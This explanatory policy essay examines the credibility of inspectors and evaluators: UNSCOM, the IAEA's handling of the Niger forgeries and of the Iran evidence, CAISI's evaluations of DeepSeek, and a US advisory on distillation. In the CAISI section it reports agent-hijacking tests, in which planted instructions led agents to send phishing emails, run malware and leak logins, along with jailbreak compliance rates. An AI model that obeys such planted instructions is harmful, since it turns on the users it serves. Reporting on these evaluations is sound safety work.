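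In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this access for its own purposes. The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections to gather other information, including about Saddam Hussein's movements.

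By then the inspectors had lost access. UNSCOM withdrew them in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included units that protected Saddam, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors back in. Iraq had called them spies for years, often as an excuse for obstructing them, but the newspaper reports showed the charge was partly true.

These events damaged inspectors' access to Iraq, but they do not show that UNSCOM's findings were false. The American-led survey after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and that its capacity to make more had largely disappeared under the inspections. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, and in March 2003 their new chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that he had much less information about the years since 1998, according to the United Nations (2003).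 Governments that suspected Iraq of rearming could point to that gap.

Blix's organization, UNMOVIC, had replaced UNSCOM and operated under different rules. The UN employed its inspectors directly and paid for the work from Iraq's oil revenue, so Iraq bore the cost without controlling the spending. Blix also insisted that governments give intelligence to the inspectors and get none in return. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, and about a dozen governments had given it information. These rules couldn't stop an inspector from secretly reporting home, but UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM, didn't need staff whose salaries came from another government.

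### Forged documents and aluminium tubes

UNMOVIC shared the inspections with the IAEA, which looked for nuclear weapons work. American officials claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and had ordered high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Governments that wanted a particular answer had passed both claims to the agency. Its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, rejected both in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* on 7 March 2003 and told the Security Council how his staff had checked them.

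The Niger claim rested on documents that described a uranium sale between 1999 and 2001. Both governments denied the sale when inspectors questioned them. Iraq said that one of its officials had visited Niger in February 1999, which might have started the story. The inspectors then obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared its form, contents and signatures with those of the suspicious documents. One of the suspicious letters, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Outside experts agreed with the IAEA that the documents were "not authentic".

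The tubes were harder to assess because they were real and Iraq had tried to buy them. Iraq said they were for 81 mm rockets, but it had asked for more precise dimensions than a simple rocket seemed to need. The inspectors studied designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. They learned that Iraqi engineers had taken the original specifications from a few imported rockets before 1987. The copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications. A team of international experts in making centrifuges concluded that the tubes were "not likely" to be for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. ElBaradei stated this conclusion less firmly than the one about the documents, as the evidence warranted.

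The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, replied that the agency had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991, just before it discovered a secret programme. This was a fair reason for caution. Powell also said that a European country had evidence that the tubes were more precise than rockets would require. The UN's account of the speech includes no defence of the Niger documents.

Four days later, the CIA conceded the point in a secret memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), writing, "We do not dispute the IAEA Director General's conclusion". It added that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it gave them to the IAEA in February. But the CIA did not release the memo until 2019. Five days after the memo was written, Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week.

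The IAEA's finding could not have removed the whole case for war, which also included chemical and biological weapons. Blix was still asking for months of further work on those. Powell argued that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, so a lack of evidence against it was not enough. The finding also came late, when a large army was already in place, and the United States was prepared to act without the Security Council.

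The agency may have had more influence on governments that had not taken sides. The United States and Britain failed to win enough support for a second resolution and withdrew it on 17 March. France had threatened a veto and public opinion in many countries opposed the war, so nobody can say how much the inspectors' reports contributed.

ElBaradei kept his job even though the United States opposed giving him a third term. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the US had intercepted his phone calls with Iranian diplomats. The US found too little support for its position and dropped its opposition in June 2005.

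### Iran and the Israeli documents

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA concluded that several sites in Iran had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organization replied the same day that the accusations were "based on forged documents", according to Iran International's *Iran dismisses IAEA report as biased and influenced by political pressure* (2025). Three days later, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna said in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the IAEA's main assessments came entirely from Israeli material. In August, Mohammad Eslami, the head of the atomic energy organization, still spoke of a "fabricated and fake dossier", according to Iran International's *Iran nuclear dispute entirely based on fabricated Israeli data, official says* (2025).

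Israel did supply much of the material. In 2018 agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post says the archive provided significant portions of the IAEA's information about Iran. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says the agency has the entire archive. Israel is Iran's enemy and had been lobbying for action against it, so Iran had good reason to ask how the agency checked what it received.

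How much forgery could explain varies from one claim to another.

| The IAEA's claim | What it rests on | Could forged documents explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan had traces of man-made uranium | Samples that its inspectors took in 2019 and 2020 | No. Somebody would have had to plant uranium |
| Containers came and went at Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018 | Satellite images | No, though Iran disputes what the containers held |
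| Iran made neutron sources for testing at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 | Apparently documents, as Iran had cleared the site before inspectors came in 2004 | Yes, unless the agency has evidence it has not published |
| Iran carried out four large explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 | Partly photographs that Iran says came from Israel | Possibly |

Iran does not deny that uranium particles were found at Turquzabad and Varamin, but says saboteurs probably put them there. The saboteurs would have needed uranium with a particular signature, because the agency reported that particles from Turquzabad matched some from a declared laboratory in Tehran. Iran replied that it had never seen this comparison. It also said its security services had found signs of sabotage and that supporting documents could follow "in due course". Rafael Grossi told the Board in June that Iran had still not given a technically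 credible explanation (UN News, 2025).

The forgery charge doesn't explain the traces of uranium, but it is harder to dismiss for the detailed claims about weapons work. After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly urged the IAEA to inspect Turquzabad in 2018, Grossi's predecessor replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that the agency "does not take any information at face value". The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes material from third parties as a very small part of what the agency uses. But that describes its work in general, and third parties could still have supplied most of the evidence about one demolished building.

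In a statement about Iran, the IAEA (2009) acknowledged that it had "limited means to determine the veracity" of information supplied to it independently, and relied on comparing it with other sources and its own findings. It also said that it shares supplied information with the accused state as far as it can, and that its reports to the Board include only what the providers have allowed it to share with Iran. An accuser can therefore influence what the accused may see and answer, even if every document is genuine.

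In 2003 ElBaradei could describe his checks because Niger had opened its files. Only Iran has the originals needed for a similar comparison, and Amano said the IAEA does not publicly discuss issues related to third-party information. In *Iran response to IAEA Board report*, soldierofthepen (2025), a long-serving member of the agency's safeguards staff, called Iran's accusation of political bias unjustified but thought some of its points rang true.

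Iran also objected that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past work in 2015. That is a reasonable complaint about two sites the agency had stopped treating as outstanding, but it doesn't make the archive false, and the agency received the archive after 2015.

After Israel attacked Iran in June, Iran accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse. Grossi answered that his warnings "could never be conceived as a justification" for war, according to Stickings (2025). The report could be true even if Israel exploited it.

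Inspectors also need protection from the state they are inspecting. Albright and colleagues describe the agency's evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A government that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and the buildings to be inspected.

### The American evaluations of DeepSeek

The Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad, funds CAISI and appoints its leaders. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published results comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks.

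NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model did better than DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

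The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company, so it had no evidence about French or Canadian models. A reader in Beijing could take the statement as proof that CAISI had written the report to please Lutnick, and a reader in Nairobi might at least wonder whether it had.

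The announcement left out details that would have helped such readers. It did not give the underlying hijacking rates, so "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. It also did not explain that CAISI had run DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers. This kept DeepSeek from interfering, but it also removed any filters the company's own service might apply, whereas a closed American model comes with whatever filters its developer has added. The fairest comparison was with gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, but the announcement grouped the American models together. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, but reported no similar test for American government narratives.

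Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, called the evaluation a political attack and pointed out that it had found no hidden back door or spyware. He was right that vulnerability to jailbreaks is different from spying, but users still need to know about it. Earlier evidence also supported the main result. In January 2025 the American company Cisco reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests, although an open-weight model from the American company Meta failed to block 96% of them in the same test. CAISI's measurement for R1-0528 was therefore probably sound, and anyone could download the weights to check it, but contrasting Chinese with American models was misleading.

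CAISI did much better in its next report. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own scores implied a gap of about two months. This time CAISI explained that it had run the model on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its set-up worked, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

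| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Software, with secret tasks | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning, with mostly secret tasks | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
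| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science or mathematics, so the eight-month figure depends a lot on which tests CAISI included and on its decision to give five subject areas equal weight. CAISI chose the tests in advance, so it could not pick them to fit the results, but it could still have expected some of them to favour American models. DeepSeek could not have trained on secret tasks, but outsiders can't check the ones in PortBench, which CAISI built itself. CAISI could publish a cryptographic hash of those tasks now and release them when it retires the test.

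One CAISI result went against the department's interest. In 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This is some evidence that officials were not dictating the numbers. It is weaker evidence about CAISI's later work, because the department has dropped its ban on political interference.

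### The advisory on copying American models

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They alleged that the companies had used middlemen to get around regional restrictions, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

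The agencies named the companies, the models and the abilities copied, but their account of who was responsible contains no logs, account records or comparisons of model outputs that an outsider could check. Much of the evidence presumably belongs to American developers, which compete with the accused companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to three of the companies.

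The dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies said that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and dated the campaign carelessly. Even so, a hostile government could have used the mistake to cast doubt on the rest of the advisory.

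The Chinese replies did not address whether the companies had used the accounts and middlemen described in the US claims. According to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", and the companies that reporters contacted did not immediately respond. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless but also described distillation as a normal practice that American companies follow too. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had provided no evidence, which was a fair complaint about what they had published. If American companies also distil Chinese models, it may be hypocritical to condemn the practice, but that doesn't show that the Chinese companies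 are innocent.

American developers could make it easier to test an accusation that a Chinese company copied their models. The agencies already advise developers to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect copying. A developer could deposit a fingerprint of a set of distinctive wrong answers with a scientific academy in an uncommitted country, then give those answers to suspicious accounts. If a Chinese company later released an open-weight model that repeated many of them, anyone could check the match. Ordinary resemblance would not be enough to show copying, because a new model could have learned from the large amount of text by American models on the internet.

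### Pressure on AI developers

AI developers produce many safety findings themselves, and governments can punish those developers. The best-known example, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, was about military use of the company's model Claude rather than a safety finding. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut it out of defence work.

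A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A government that can designate a company over contract terms could also do so over an unwelcome safety report. There is no evidence that this has happened, but other companies may become wary of publishing such reports even without being threatened.

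Governments can also influence which outsiders get to test a model. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and that British officials feared companies were falling into line with American protectionism. Global Times has its own reasons to repeat such a story, but the institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, even if its director and budget are secure.

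### Mixed teams, fixed terms, shared funding and checks on evidence

Hiring staff from many countries makes it harder for one government to control a result, because rivals watch one another. It doesn't prevent spying and may make it more likely. If each of 20 inspectors had a 5% chance of secretly reporting to a government, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. An inspectorate therefore also has to limit what each person can see and take away. The accused state may also object to certain nationalities. Iran withdrew its approval of inspectors from three European states, as its safeguards agreement allows, and argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency still had 125 people in its Iran office. But the agency said it had lost experienced inspectors, and a headcount doesn't measure experience.

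States often prefer to send their own inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study of 31 arms control agreements, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements between two states. Each government could trust its own inspectors, but outsiders had to choose which of two interested parties to believe. International institutions handled only 21% of all the arrangements studied, but 9 of the 13 that allowed inspections on suspicion of a violation. That fits the idea that hostile states need a third party, but 13 cases are too few to prove it.

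A single fixed term would protect the head from being voted out mid-term, as Bustani was, and from being denied re-election, as Watson was. Members could still remove a head for misconduct after an independent hearing, with two-thirds of all members in favour. Under that rule, the United States would have needed 97 votes against Bustani, rather than the 48 it got. The rule would also protect incompetent heads, so members would need the power to suspend a head on full pay during the hearing.

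Pooled funding limits a single donor's leverage. If a country that pays 22% of the budget stopped paying, a reserve equal to a year's spending would cover the gap for about four and a half years. Voluntary contributions also need scrutiny. According to Iran's figures, the IAEA's spending on safeguards there in 2024 included 22.6 million euros from the regular budget and 4.3 million, about 16% of the total, from voluntary or other extra contributions. If the agency published who gave the extra money and on what conditions, readers could judge whether it affected the agency's independence.

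None of these arrangements would have exposed the Niger forgeries. To catch such forgeries, inspectors have to treat supplied documents as leads until they find evidence of their own. Suppose 20% of the documents an accuser supplies are forged and the checks never reject a genuine one. If the checks catch 90% of the forgeries, about 2% of the documents that pass will be forged. If they catch only half, about 11% will be. Nobody outside the IAEA knows what share of forgeries its checks catch. The agency could measure this by having another organization mix known forgeries in with the documents it receives, as laboratories do with control samples, and could publish the result without revealing any source.

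Inspectors could also state in a report whether each conclusion rests on their own measurements, on supplied material they have confirmed, or on supplied material alone. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* describes a proposal to adopt the OPCW's approach, in which an accusing state presents its case to the Executive Council. Governments would sometimes keep quiet to protect a spy, but inspectors would no longer have to vouch for evidence that the government supplying it won't defend.

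Even a credible inspectorate may not prevent a crisis. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who supports an international agency for AI, made this point about the bombing of Iran in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He thought the IAEA largely had the expertise and neutrality an inspectorate needs, and that no one really doubted its main conclusions. Iran does dispute some of them, but agreement on the facts would not have settled what Israel and the United States were willing to tolerate.

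The evaluators in State A's case could adopt most of these protections.

| Question | What the evaluators could arrange | What State A could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the head? | A science academy in an uncommitted country appoints the head for a single five-year term, and removal requires a hearing | The academy's own government could put pressure on it |
| Who supplies money, staff and equipment? | No government pays more than a tenth, and the team employs its staff directly | The chips and cloud services come from a rival country |
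| Who supplies the evidence? | The team downloads the weights itself and confirms any tip with its own tests | A rival's tip decided which model the team tested |

State A's complaint about the tip would be reasonable even if all 20 runs were conducted honestly. A team that tests only one country's models could publish only true findings and still mislead readers about which models are dangerous. The evaluators could respond by testing every model above a published level of ability, wherever it was built, and running the same simulated intrusion on the leading models from State A's rivals.
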